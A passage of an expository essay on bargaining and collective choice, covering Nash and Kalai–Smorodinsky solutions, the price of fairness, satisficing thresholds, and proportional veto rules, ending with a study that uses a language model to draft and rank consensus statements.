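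- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution compares each party's gain with the most it could gain without pushing anyone below d. Those maximum gains are 50 for A, 30 for B and 10 for C. Q gives them 30%, 50% and 100% of their maximums, and R gives them 100%, 100% and 20%. The solution makes the smallest percentage as large as possible, so it picks Q.

The Nash solution responds to proportional changes in gains. Moving from Q to R multiplies A's gain by 3⅓, doubles B's and divides C's by five, so the product of the gains rises by a third. Under all three solutions, C keeps at least 40 and the order of proposals does not affect the result. But like the unanimity rule, they depend on the starting point.

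### Nash's axioms

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) considered two people who know each other's preferences and can draw lots among their options, which makes the feasible set convex. He derived the product rule from four conditions.

1. Efficiency: the parties don't settle for a point if another would give both of them more.
2. Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
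3. Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of a party's utility scale makes no difference to the outcome.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose some point from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

To prove the result, we can rescale the utilities so that d is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have a total above 2, because a lottery with a small chance of that point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that treats the parties symmetrically and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the solution for the square, and independence makes it the solution for the original set too. Scale invariance lets us undo the rescaling without changing the outcome.

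On the rescaled axes, the Nash solution is (1, 1), which has both the largest total and the largest minimum, so the utilitarian sum and maximin also select it. But the rescaling depends on the options available, as do the weights that make the utilitarian sum reproduce maximin's choice.

Nash gives the example of Bill and Jack, who have nine goods between them and no money. In his solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, which is the highest possible total but has a product of only 56. If Bill gave up the ball but Jack kept the toy, Bill would gain 8 and Jack 6. The smaller gain would then be as large as any swap allows, but the product would be only 48.

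Because of scale invariance, the solution doesn't require anyone to compare Bill's points with Jack's. But this also means it can't take need into account, and it can favour the party with less to fear from failure. Suppose A and B can divide £100 and get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is the amount A receives, while B is more cautious about gambles and has a utility equal to the square root of B's share. The product of their utilities is largest when A gets about £67 and B about £33, so if B is cautious because B is poor, the poorer person gets less.

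### When new possibilities make someone worse off

The Nash solution can also leave a party worse off when the available options improve. Suppose A and B get nothing if they disagree, and can draw lots among options worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75). The Nash solution gives them 75 each. If an option worth (100, 70) is added, it becomes the solution because its product is larger, 7,000 against 5,625. B's payoff falls from 75 to 70, even though the most B could get for any given gain to A is at least as high as before.

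In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a solution that avoids this. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with a monotonicity condition. If new possibilities let B get at least as much as before for every gain to A, and the most A could get stays the same, B must not end up worse off. In the example, each party's maximum is still 100, so their solution gives both about 77, using a lottery between (0, 100) and (100, 70).

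Without independence, an option that nobody chooses can affect the result. Suppose we add a sixth option to the river example that gives A 240 and leaves B and C at 40, with no gain. A's maximum gain rises from 50 to 200, so Q now gives A only 7.5% of its maximum. The smallest percentage under R is still C's 20%, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice changes from Q to R, which gives A 35 more points. The Nash and egalitarian choices don't change.

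Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studied solutions that give the parties gains in fixed proportions. The egalitarian solution is the case in which the gains are equal. It satisfies a stronger monotonicity condition, that no expansion of the feasible set makes any party worse off. *Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* notes that this condition is incompatible with scale invariance on the bargaining problems Nash considered. The egalitarian solution therefore depends on the units used for each party's gains. If we multiply C's numbers by eight, the smallest gain is 15 under Q and 16 under R, so the solution changes from Q to R.

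The Nash solution violates monotonicity, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates independence, and Kalai's egalitarian solution violates scale invariance. A group has less reason to insist on scale invariance if it can compare its members' gains. Otherwise, it has to choose between monotonicity and independence.

### Three parties and lotteries

With more than two parties, giving everyone the same fraction of their maximum gain can leave some parties with less than they could have had without making anyone else worse off. Haruo Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) therefore extends the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by applying leximin to these fractions.

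If A, B and C can draw lots among the five river options, all three solutions give a lottery between R and T. The rounded expected utilities are as follows.

| Solution | Chance of R | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 65% | 69 | 68 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, with Imai's extension | 61% | 66 | 68 | 51 |
| Egalitarian, with leximin | 42% | 55 | 67 | 55 |

The disagreement point sets a minimum for each party's expected utility, but a party can still end up with less after the draw. A accepts each of these lotteries because it gives A an expected utility above 40, but A gets only 30 if the draw selects T.

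The last row also departs from Kalai's exact rule, which would hold B to about 55, the same as A and C, even though B could have 67 without making them worse off. Leximin avoids this waste but is not strongly monotonic. For example, if the best available deal gives two parties gains of 1 and 2, and a new deal offers them 1.5 each, leximin switches to the new deal and the second party's gain falls from 2 to 1.5.

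### One formula from the sum to the minimum

A single family of rules contains the sum, the product and maximin. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace it to work on inequality by the economist Anthony Atkinson in 1970. For positive utilities, it maximizes

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1. The number α ≥ 0 measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the sum. At α = 1 it ranks options by the product of utilities, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. As α grows without limit, it approaches maximin. The same rules can be written as averages, with the ordinary mean at α = 0, the geometric mean at α = 1 and the minimum at the far end.

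Applied to the utilities in the original table, the formula selects P if α is below about 0.17, R if α is between about 0.17 and 5, and Q if α is higher. If it is applied to gains over S instead, the vetoes remove P and T, and the switch from R to Q comes at about 1.1, so Nash's rule, at α = 1, only just selects R. Most of the difference comes from the baseline. C's utility of 42 under R looks moderate measured from zero, but it is a gain of only 2 over S, which is very small next to gains of 50 and 30.

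α = 1 is the only case in which the parties' units never matter, because doubling all of one party's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. At any other value of α, the group has to compare units before it can use the formula.

### The price of fairness

Moving from the sum to one of the other rules usually lowers the total. In 2011 Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis defined the price of fairness as the fraction of the largest possible total that the group loses by using a fair rule instead of the sum. They found upper limits for maximin and for proportional fairness, an engineering term for maximizing the product of utilities. The limits assume that the feasible set is convex and bounded, that utilities are never negative and that each party could get the same maximum if the others' utilities didn't matter. With n parties, the limits are

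- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin;
- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness.

For two parties, maximin loses at most 11.1% of total utility and proportional fairness at most 8.6%. For ten parties, the limits are 66.9% and 46.8%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) shows that the formula behind the proportional fairness limits is exact only when the number of parties is a perfect square. The true worst-case loss under proportional fairness is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, for two parties and about 46.7% for ten.

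Bertsimas and colleagues use a communication network to show how such large losses can arise. Suppose ten users share five links, each with a capacity of 1. Five users each need a different link, and the other five each need all the links at once. Maximizing the sum gives each of the first five users a whole link, for a total of 5, and gives the others nothing. Maximin gives all ten users 1/6, for a total of about 1.67, which is a loss of two thirds. The product rule gives 0.5 to each of the first five users and 0.1 to each of the others, for a total of 3. This is a loss of 40%, but every user gets some capacity.

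Bertsimas and colleagues also measured how much a rule lowers the smallest utility compared with maximin. In the network, the product rule lowers it from 1/6 to 1/10, a loss of 40%, and maximizing the sum lowers it to zero. For a given number of parties, raising α reduces the worst-case loss in the smallest utility and increases the worst-case loss in total utility.

These figures are worst cases, so actual losses may be smaller. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites a study by Dickerson and colleagues that found fairness lowers the total only slightly in the standard model of kidney exchange. In the river example, moving from P to R lowers the total by about 4%, and moving to Q lowers it by about 24%. The formulas don't cover this example because it has a fixed list of options and C can get at most 65, while A and B can get 100.

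The price of fairness can be much higher when the parties' maximum utilities are unequal. Suppose A and B divide a resource that would be worth 1,000 to A and 1 to B if either had all of it. The product rule gives each of them half, because it ignores units, and the total falls from 1,000 to about 500. If the utilities are comparable, this is a large loss for a tiny benefit to B. Maximin on the raw numbers lowers the total further, to about 2, because it gives A only about a thousandth of the resource so that each gets a utility of almost 1. The price of fairness therefore has a clear meaning only where the utilitarian sum does, since both add up different parties' utilities.

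### Threats and the disagreement point

The main objection to bargaining solutions is that they reward a party for being able to harm the others. Nash's 1950 paper ruled this out by assuming that neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats matter. Each party commits to what it will do if they don't agree, and these commitments determine the disagreement point.

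Suppose A and B can divide 100 points in any way and would get 40 each without a deal. All three solutions split the remaining 20 points equally, so each party gets 50. Now suppose A can threaten an action that would lower B's fallback by 30 and A's own by 10. The disagreement point becomes (30, 10), and an equal split of the remaining 60 points gives A 60 and B 40. A gains ten points from a threat that it never carries out. A's share is 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks of A and B, so a threat benefits the party making it whenever it would hurt the other party more.

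Threats can also overcome C's veto in the river example. Suppose A and B can cut off C's water if talks fail, without losing anything themselves. Their fallbacks stay at 40, while C's depends on how much they can harm C.

| C's fallback | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | R | Q | Q |
| 0 | R | R | R |
| −25 | P | R | P |

When C's fallback is −25, C prefers P, which gives it 10, to no agreement. The Nash and egalitarian solutions then count P as a gain of 35 for C. C still has a formal right to refuse, but that right is worth much less.

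One reply is that a bargaining solution predicts what rational parties will agree to, so it has to account for real threats. This fits Nash's aim of working out how much satisfaction each person should expect from a situation. But he also described the solution as one the parties might accept as a fair bargain, and a result isn't fair just because extortion can achieve it. Anyone who recommends a solution to a group therefore has to defend the disagreement point separately.

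Another reply is that many threats aren't believable. If cutting off the water would also ruin A, C may expect A to back down. Nash's theory of threats avoids this problem by assuming that the parties can commit to carrying out their threats. Without that assumption, threats become somewhat less effective, but only if carrying them out would seriously hurt the party making them. Even then, a party that expects to bargain again may carry out such a threat so that others believe its next one.

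An arbitrator could instead fix the disagreement point at what each party would have if the others left it alone. C's fallback would then stay at 40 whatever A and B threatened. This is probably the best reply for a group that can enforce it, but it depends on a prior judgment about who is entitled to what. If A is upstream and stops letting water through, A may be harming C or only withdrawing a favour. The factory smoke in Rae's argument raised the same difficulty for unanimity. The reply also doesn't remove advantages that involve no threat. If A would have 60 without a deal and B only 20, an equal split of the remaining 20 points gives A 70 and B 30.

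A group could also drop the disagreement point and use the sum or maximin. Threats then don't affect which option the rule picks, though a party that can do better alone may refuse to take part. C gets 50 under maximin whatever A and B threaten, but only 10 under the sum, even if nobody threatens it.

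## Satisficing, and what to do when nothing is acceptable to everyone

A group has to compare all its options to apply the sum, maximin or a bargaining solution. Under a satisficing rule, it can stop at the first option that gives each party at least its threshold. Herbert Simon proposed thresholds for people who can't examine everything. Moral philosophers later used them for other purposes, and those uses need different defences.

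### Thresholds for searching, for acting and for sharing

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. She would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but the offers come one at a time, and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. If she knew how likely each offer was, she could work out the lowest price she should accept each day. Simon showed that this price equals the amount she can expect to get later if she doesn't sell that day. Suppose she gets one offer a day for three days, and every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely. On the last day she takes whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average. So she should refuse anything below $15,000 on the second day and anything below $16,250 on the first.

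Sellers rarely know the odds of getting a particular offer. Simon thought they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until they accept one. In 1956 he called this kind of behaviour "satisficing". A threshold can also save work when all the options are available from the start. Simon estimated that, in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In two positions he tried, a player who looked only for a clearly good line had to examine fewer than 100 sequences of moves.

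In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed satisficing as a moral standard, on which an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if the agent knows of something better. Consequentialists usually hold the stricter view that an act is right only if no alternative has better consequences, which seems to forbid a trip to the cinema whenever the money could do more good elsewhere.

Sufficiency views judge what people have against a threshold. Harry Frankfurt argued that economic equality doesn't matter in itself and that the moral question is whether each person has enough. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?*, explains that by "enough" Frankfurt meant a standard of reasonable contentment, which involves no comparison with other people.

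Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, arrived at a sufficiency view partly through an objection to maximin that resembles Harsanyi's expensive-treatment case. Maximin would require giving a chocolate to one person in serious pain rather than relieving a thousand others whose pain is almost as bad. Crisp thought the size of a benefit and the number of people who receive it should count too. But he limited priority to people badly off enough for an impartial spectator to feel compassion for them.

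### Choosing a worse option for no reason

Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that a moral threshold can permit someone to prevent good gratuitously. If an outcome worth 100 is good enough and doing nothing would produce 150, the agent may step in and reduce the result to 100. In an earlier example from Tim Mulgan, a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. An agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag in its way or by shooting a bystander, Bob, whose body will fall on the track. If 90% of the best possible result is good enough, she may shoot Bob.

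Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, replies that the limit should be on how much effort morality can demand. On his view, an agent must do as much good as she can with a certain amount of willpower. If she chooses to try harder, she must do as much good as that effort allows. If pushing the sandbag takes no more willpower than shooting Bob, she has to push it.

In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater (2023) changes the case so that pushing the sandbag takes slightly more willpower than shooting Bob, and both take more than morality can demand. Shooting Bob then does as much good as the agent can do at that level of effort, so Chappell's rule permits it. Chappell could raise how much effort morality demands, but Slater argues that amendments either leave similar counterexamples or make the theory too demanding again.

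Bradley's and Slater's objections affect a group that knows all its options, but not Simon's seller, who takes $16,000 because she doesn't know whether a better offer will come. In the river example, a common threshold of 40 gives an acceptable set of S, Q and R. If the group picks S, it passes up an improvement for all three parties. Picking Q over R is different, because C would lose eight points under R. The group can therefore meet the objection to picking S by removing any option that has a Pareto improvement in the set, which leaves Q and R.

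### From the status quo to the maximin value

Suppose the group starts with a common threshold of zero and raises it. Each option stays acceptable until the threshold passes the utility of whoever does worst under it. P drops out above 10, T above 30, S above 40, R above 42 and Q above 50. The highest common threshold that leaves any option is therefore

max over x of minᵢ uᵢ(x),

which is the maximin value, and the last option left is the one that maximin picks.

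Thomas Nagel described a similar idea as choosing the result that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". According to Crisp, Derek Parfit suggested that this makes the degree of acceptability to everyone as high as possible. Crisp answered that the better-off might still not accept the result. A gets 55 under Q and could get 90 under R, so A may well reject Q even though it passes a higher common threshold than any other option.

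The group could instead start with each party's threshold at its utility under the status quo, as the unanimity rule does, and raise every threshold by the same amount until one option is left. That option is the one whose smallest gain for any party is largest, as in the egalitarian bargaining solution. Here it is Q again, because the status quo, S, gives everyone 40, so the party that gains least is also the one with the lowest utility. If T were the status quo, C would veto any move away from it.

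### When overlapping views guarantee agreement

How often a group has no option acceptable to everyone depends on how its members' views overlap. *Voting in agreeable societies* (Berg, Norine and colleagues, 2008) studies this for approval voting, in which each voter marks every option she finds acceptable. It begins with options on a line, such as political positions or room temperatures, and assumes that each voter accepts an unbroken stretch of the line.

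If each voter accepts a continuous range of options on a single scale, and every two voters share an acceptable option, then some option is acceptable to everyone. Suppose three housemates accept temperatures of 17–21, 19–23 and 20–25 degrees. The highest lower limit is 20 and the lowest upper limit is 21, so all three accept anything from 20 to 21. This works for any number of housemates, because the range with the highest lower limit must overlap the range with the lowest upper limit. This is the simplest case of a theorem Eduard Helly proved in 1913.

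In the river example with a threshold of 50, we can line up the options as P, R, Q, T. A accepts the first three, B accepts all four and C accepts the last two. Every pair has an option they both accept, and all three accept Q. At a threshold of 60, A accepts only P and R while C accepts only T, so no option is acceptable to both.

A weaker overlap still guarantees wide support. If every group of three voters includes two who share an option, at least half of all voters share one. Berg and colleagues imagine a boulevard with 14 restaurants, where each resident eats only at the five closest to home. Any three residents have 15 choices between them but only 14 restaurants, so at least two of them have a restaurant in common, and some restaurant must attract at least half the residents. More generally, if every group of m voters includes k who share an option, at least (k − 1)/(m − 1) of all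 voters share one. For example, if seven of every ten voters share an option, at least two thirds of all voters share one.

The half comes from comparing the resident whose stretch ends first with the one whose stretch begins last. If these two stretches don't overlap, everyone else's stretch must overlap one of them, so everyone else will eat at either the last restaurant in the first stretch or the first restaurant in the other. Together these two restaurants suit every resident, so one of them suits at least half. A group that can adopt two options at once could therefore satisfy everyone. *Piercing Numbers in Approval Voting* (2017) studies how many options a group needs for this in more complicated cases.

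Agreement is harder to guarantee when voters have to settle several issues at once. With two issues, each pair among three voters can have an outcome they both accept even though no outcome is acceptable to all three, and Helly's theorem requires every three voters to have an acceptable outcome in common. With d issues, it requires this of every d + 1 voters. However, agreement between every pair is enough again if each voter sets a separate range for each issue and accepts any combination within those ranges.

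Suppose that in every group of four voters, at least three can agree on an option. If each voter sets a separate acceptable range for each issue, some option is acceptable to all voters except at most one, however many issues there are. If voters make trade-offs between two issues, such as accepting higher taxes only in return for better services, Berg and colleagues prove only that at least about 9% of voters agree on some option, although they think a better guarantee probably exists. Separate ranges don't always secure a majority either. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) proves that if only two voters in every group of three are sure to agree, at least 1/(2d) of all voters agree on some option when there are d issues, or a quarter when there are two. Berg and colleagues mention a two-issue case in which no option is acceptable to more than three eighths of voters.

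With more than one issue, these guarantees depend on the group being able to choose any combination of positions. They can fail when the group has only a short list of candidates.

### Repairs for an empty set

Suppose each party in the river example sets its threshold at 60. No option reaches the threshold for all three. The table shows how far each option falls short.

| Option | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | C's shortfall | Total | Largest | Parties satisfied |
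|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| T | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 2 |

Simon suggested that a searcher who finds no acceptable option can look for more options or expect less. He once gave students and friends a problem that included a gamble between a large profit and ruin, and many tried to invent safer alternatives instead of choosing from those he had allowed. The river towns could also look for new options. Lotteries among the existing five don't help enough, because none gives the worst-off party more than 55.3 on average. Payments that transfer points one for one would help enough. If A and B adopt P and give C 25 points each, the three end up with 75, 75 and 60. With such payments, the highest threshold that everyone can reach is a third of the largest total,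 or 70, so the group should first pick the option with the largest sum and then share the gains.

If the group can't find a new option, it can lower every threshold by the same amount until an option passes, which makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. At 50 this gives Q, the maximin choice.

Lowering thresholds "by the same amount" requires a common scale. In *Fallback bargaining*, Brams and Kilgour (2001) describe a version that needs only rankings. Each party lists its favourite option, then all add their second choices, then their third, and so on until some option is on every list. For example, A's order might be P, R, Q, S, T; B's might be P, R, T, Q, S; and C's might be T, Q, R, S, P. After three steps R is on all three lists, so R wins. Fallback bargaining also protects whoever does worst, but it measures how badly they do by rank. In this example, nobody gets worse than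 their third choice. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) note that the rule is also called "unanimity compromise" and "Rawlsian arbitration rule".

Another repair is to minimize the total shortfall. R then wins with 18, against 20 for Q. This rule behaves like maximin when the threshold is only just out of reach and like the utilitarian sum when it is very high. In the example, it picks Q for common thresholds from 50 to 59, R from 59 to 96, and P above 96. Once the threshold is higher than anyone's utility under any option, each extra point to any party reduces the total shortfall by one point, so the option with the smallest total shortfall also has the largest sum.

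Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, study both ways of comparing shortfalls, by their total and by the largest one, with ties broken by the next largest. Sufficiency theorists who want to minimize insufficiency have to choose between them, and the choice can matter considerably. In the choice between R and Q, A gains 35 points if the group goes by the total, and C gains eight if it goes by the largest shortfall.

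The group could instead count the parties who reach 60. P, R and T then tie with two each. This is a utilitarian sum in which each party's utility is 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) derives this ranking from a short list of conditions, including that it makes no difference which person gets what. But a head count treats C's 10 under P and its 42 under R as equally bad, and it ranks Q, which nearly satisfies everyone, equal to S. Basili and colleagues report that even some defenders of sufficiency reject the head count as a guide to redistribution.

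Finally, the group can fall back on a default. If the default is the status quo, the group keeps S, as it would under unanimity when a proposal fails. S has the largest total shortfall of the five, and all three parties prefer both Q and R to it. The default's one use is to give the parties a reason to agree on something else.

Basili and colleagues suggest that a sufficiency standard should mainly signal that something needs fixing, and that the remedy may follow egalitarian or utilitarian principles. On that view, an empty set of acceptable options is a useful warning, but the group must still choose between maximin and the sum. The parties would do better to agree on a repair before they set their thresholds, because A and C will favour different repairs once they can see which option each repair selects.

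### Gaining a veto by asking for more

When each party names its own threshold, it can block an option by claiming it isn't good enough. Suppose everyone would actually accept 40, and the group has already removed S because Q and R are better for everyone. If C claims to need 45, only Q remains. If A claims to need 60 while C is honest, only R remains. If both exaggerate, nothing is acceptable and they end up with S, which is worse for both than giving way. This is a game of Chicken, in which each side wants to stand firm only if the other yields. Brams and Kilgour find the same danger in fallback bargaining when parties can declare that they prefer no agreement to anything below a certain point. They think the risk may deter exaggeration, especially among people who know little about each other's preferences.

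*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) gives less reason for optimism. In its model with three parties, every equilibrium involves delay if the probability that a declared minimum share binds is below about 63%. For example, suppose the probability is 50% and each failed round shrinks the sum by a tenth. In one equilibrium, each party demands about 45%. They can agree only when at most one declaration binds, which happens half the time. Each party therefore expects about 30% of the original sum, compared with a third if they agreed at once. No party can do better by lowering only its own demand.

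How much an exaggeration achieves depends on the repair. Suppose all three begin at 60 and C raises its claim above 80. If the group lowers every threshold by the same amount, T replaces Q and C gets 65 instead of 50. If the group minimizes total shortfall, it still picks R, because once C's claim is out of reach under every option, raising it further adds the same amount to each total. Under a head count, a party that demands more than any option offers only removes itself from the count. But A could raise its claim to 95, which would take R out of the three-way tie and leave P and T. (Hervé Moulin's work on vetoes offers another remedy, a limit on how much each coalition can block.)

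A group could also collectively choose a single threshold for everyone. Basili and colleagues find that writers on sufficiency say little about who should set the threshold. They prove that some voting methods, including simple majority with an odd number of voters, give nobody a reason to lie, provided that each voter has an ideal threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it. On a single scale, majority rule selects the median. If three voters want 40, 45 and 60, the result is 45. The voter who wants 60 can't raise it by asking for 100, and the voter who wants 40 can only move it further from 40 by misstating her preference.

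The condition on preferences matters because parties may care more about which option wins than about the threshold itself. Suppose the river group maximizes the sum among acceptable options and, if no option is acceptable, minimizes total shortfall. A common threshold of 42 then leads to R, 45 to Q and 60 to R. A prefers both 42 and 60 to 45, so the proof doesn't cover A. It may have a reason to vote for a threshold it doesn't believe in.

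## Limited vetoes: giving each group a share of blocking power

A party with a full veto can hold out for better terms, and a party that sets its own threshold can exaggerate it until no option meets it. Both problems arise because nothing limits how many options one party can rule out. Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, proposed that any coalition (a set of parties who act together) may block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the group.

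### How a coalition blocks an option

Suppose n parties choose among m options. A coalition of k parties blocks option x if all its members prefer the same s other options to x, and

k/n + s/m > 1.

The options that no coalition blocks form the proportional veto core. A small coalition can block an option only if its members agree that nearly all the others are better, while a large one needs to agree on only a few better options. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives the number of options a coalition can rule out as mk/n, rounded up, minus one, where m is the number of options, k is the size of the coalition and n is the total number of parties. With five options and three parties, one party can rule out one option, two can rule out three, and all three together can rule out four.

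In the river example, A ranks the options P, R, Q, S, T from best to worst. B ranks them P, R, T, Q, S, and C ranks them T, Q, R, S, P. Each party can block its last choice, so A blocks T, B blocks S and C blocks P. Two parties together can block an option if they both prefer at least two others to it. A and B can therefore block Q, because both prefer P and R to it, but they can't block R, because P is the only option they both prefer to it. C prefers T and Q to R, but it can't block R with A or B, because both of them prefer R to T and Q. R is the only option left.

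The result doesn't depend on where the group starts. If T is the status quo, a full veto lets C keep it forever, but here A can block it alone and the group moves to R. C's utility falls from 65 to 42, but C is still safe from P. The rule uses only rankings, so nobody has to compare A's gains with C's losses. No one can gain by lying in this example. A and B would rather have P, but C can block it whatever they report. C would rather have Q or T, but A and B can block those. In other cases lying can help. Ianovski and Kondratev show that a voter who judges a set of possible winners by its worst member can quickly work out how to manipulate the core.

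They also give an example with 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The 40 can block a because they are more than a third of the group and prefer both other options. Everyone prefers b to c, so c is blocked too. The 60 cannot block b, because they prefer only one option to it and would therefore have to be more than two thirds of the group. The core therefore selects b, whereas majority rule selects a. Which is better depends on what the group is choosing. If the options are meeting times, most people can probably attend at b, while a would leave the hall half empty. If the options are candidates for prime minister, b would face a hostile majority and might achieve very little.

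### Successive vetoes and the limit on blocking power

The economist Dennis Mueller proposed a simpler procedure in 1978. Each voter makes a proposal, and the status quo is added to the list. Each voter in turn then strikes out the remaining option they like least. Because there is one more option than there are voters, one option is left at the end.

Moulin extended this to any number of options by splitting the vetoes into smaller units. In the river example, we can give each party eight vetoes and require five to remove an option. Removing all five options would take 25 vetoes and the parties have only 24, so at least one option must survive. A spends five vetoes on T, B spends five on S and C spends five on P. A and B together use five of their remaining six vetoes to remove Q. That leaves one veto between A and B and three for C. All four go to R, which survives because it is one veto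 short of removal.

The survivor is always in the core. Suppose A and B could block the survivor, x. They would then both prefer at least two other options to x. Since x was available throughout, neither would have spent a veto on anything it preferred to x, so all 16 of their vetoes fell on x and at most two other options. Removing those three options takes only 15 vetoes, so x would have been removed. The same argument works for one party, whose eight vetoes exceed the five needed to remove one option, and for all three, whose 24 vetoes exceed the 20 needed to remove four.

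Moulin also proved that if blocking power depends only on a coalition's size, granting more than this can leave every option blocked. In the river example, if each party could block two options, three parties with different dislikes could block all five. If two parties together could block four, they could reject any option whenever they both preferred another, so a majority cycle would leave no options. The proportional veto core is therefore the smallest set that size-based blocking rights can produce without sometimes being empty.

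Checking every coalition is impractical in a large group, since 100 parties can form about 10³⁰ of them. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this by turning the test into the problem of finding the largest flow through a network, which computers solve quickly. The core often contains several options. If many voters rank a few options at random, it includes half on average. The order in which parties use their vetoes can then decide which option survives, so Ianovski and Kondratev propose that all parties veto at once and at the same speed, a rule they call veto by consumption.

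Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, extend the idea to sets of options, such as ten binding guidelines for supervising PhD students. Because everyone must obey all ten, each group should be able to keep out a fair share of the guidelines it strongly opposes, not just get some it likes. Aziz and colleagues prove that a suitable set always exists and give rules that find one. But checking whether a given set qualifies is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

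### Common ground among unlimited texts

When a language model writes the options, there is no fixed list to count. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, replace the count with a probability. A coalition blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of other statements that the model would write with total probability q, and

k/n + q > 1 + ε.

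The margin ε makes blocking slightly harder. Without it, the core can be empty when there are infinitely many options. For example, if the options are the whole numbers and everyone prefers higher ones, the whole group blocks every number in favour of the next.

Chooi and colleagues were thinking of the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements from group members' opinions and selects one by a voting method called the Schulze rule. Suppose it writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and the voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze rule selects it. With a margin of zero, any coalition of more than 1% of the voters can block that statement if its members prefer every neutral statement to it.

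For any positive margin ε, the core contains statements with a total probability of at least ε. With ε = 0.1, a batch of 30 random statements has a 95% chance of including one from the core. Identifying it takes more work. Chooi and colleagues generate a large batch, ask a randomly chosen voter to delete her least favourite, and repeat with new random voters until one statement is left. The number of statements and answers needed grows roughly as 1/ε², and no method can do much better in the worst case. One reason is that the group may be almost evenly split between two statements, and telling which side is larger takes about 1/ε² answers, as in an opinion poll. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 statements, regardless of the size of the population.

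The experiments used much smaller samples and covered six political topics. For each test, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote 100 statements and ranked them from the point of view of 100 fictional people. Each voting method was given only 20 statements and 20 voters. The score was the smallest margin at which the chosen statement belonged to the core for all 100 voters, so lower was better. On abortion, the average score was 0.0008 for veto by consumption and 0.0075 for the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. It was 0.011 for the Schulze rule and 0.087 for plurality voting, which counts only first choices. On all six topics, plurality did worse than picking a statement at random.

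Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a compromise itself. These are the average scores on abortion, first with a mixed electorate and then with only conservative voters.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model told only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

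The model seems to have been good at predicting what a broad population would accept, but poor at predicting what this narrower group would. Veto by consumption was likely to score well because it picks from the core of the sample, and the score measures closeness to the core of the whole. The other methods' failures are more informative, although the voters were fictional and real people may rank statements differently.

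### Who sets the weights

Whether a coalition can block an option depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose A and B add two near-copies of P to the river example, one worth 101, 101 and 9 to the three parties and the other worth 102, 102 and 8. There are now seven options, and each party can block two. C blocks the two new options but can't block P, because it prefers only four options to P and would need to prefer five. A and B together can now block R, since they both prefer all three versions of P to it. P becomes the only option in the core, although no party has changed its opinion of the original five.

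The group could prevent this by making the three versions of P share the weight of one option. C can then block all of them, and R wins again. But someone has to decide which options are versions of the same thing, and A and B will probably say theirs differ in important ways. When a language model supplies the options, whoever chooses the model and its instructions has the same kind of influence. Chooi and colleagues say the voters should find the source of statements broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other things, drawing a voter at random and having the model write from that person's perspective, which ties the weights to the population.

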